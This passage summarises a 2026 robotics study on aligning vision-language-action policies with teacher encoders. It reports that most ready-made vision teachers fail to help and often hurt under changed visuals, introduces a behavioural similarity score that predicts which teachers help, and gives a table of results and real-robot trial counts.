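In *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much such gains depend on the teacher. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 16 simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each, and aligned it with 14 teachers in turn. They then ran 800 episodes with the training visuals and 800 with new textures, new lighting and five distractors. None of the 11 teachers that were ready-made vision encoders raised success by more than one point with the training visuals, and all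 of them lowered it by 10 to 39 points with the changed visuals.

Alignment can look useful if training stops early. With VGGT, a teacher trained to recover three-dimensional shape, success with the same visuals as in training was 5.25 points higher after 5,000 updates, but this advantage had disappeared by 25,000. Most failures were errors in positioning the gripper, although the teacher was supposed to improve spatial precision.

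To explain the results, the researchers measured whether images with similar features call for similar actions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images from the same task and compared the next 50 demonstrated actions. Leaving out the averaging over images and tasks, the score is

BSM = 1 − (action difference from the similar images) / (action difference from random images)

If the actions differ by 0.4 for similar images and by 1.0 for random ones, the score is 0.6. A score of zero means that similar features don't help predict the action. The idea resembles bisimulation but uses the demonstrator's actions instead of rewards and next states.

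Across the 14 teachers, this score had a correlation of 0.87 with the aligned policy's success under changed visuals, compared with only 0.17 for accuracy at recognising objects. The teachers included a network with random weights and two policies trained on the same tasks, which may have strengthened the correlation by widening the range of scores. The comparison between starting models supports the same explanation.

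| Starting model | Its score | Teacher | Teacher's score | Success, training visuals | Success, changed visuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.31 | DINOv2 | 0.51 | 33.0% → 43.8% | 2.0% → 7.8% |
| SmolVLA | 0.46 | DINOv2 | 0.51 | 54.4% → 60.6% | 8.8% → 11.1% |
| π0 | 0.52 | DINOv2 | 0.51 | 72.5% → 71.5% | 20.6% → 12.3% |
| π0.5 | 0.54 | VGGT | 0.41 | 84.0% → 83.9% | 58.1% → 47.8% |

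This may explain why Kachaev and colleagues found a benefit, since they used the original OpenVLA, which is closely related to the weakest model in the table. FiberTune's gains with π0.5 are harder to reconcile with these results. FiberTune does not align the directions that predict the action, which may avoid the harm, but the two studies used different benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing a teacher with a higher score than the student and ending the alignment once the student's score has passed the teacher's and stopped rising. For SmolVLA this meant aligning for only the first third of training, which gave 13.3% success under changed visuals. In 60 trials per policy on a real two-armed robot, SmolVLA succeeded 22 times with this method, 18 times without alignment and 12 times when aligned with VGGT. In the 30 trials per policy that used new tablecloths and distractors,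 it succeeded 6 times across the three tasks with the recommended method and 3 times without alignment. These counts are too small to establish a gain.

The only teacher that improved π0.5 was another copy of π0.5, trained on demonstrations from scenes with random textures, lighting and distractors. Aligning with this teacher raised the student's success rate under changed visuals from 58% to about 83%, even though it trained only on plain scenes. The robustness came from the teacher's varied demonstrations, and anyone who has such demonstrations could also train the policy on them directly.
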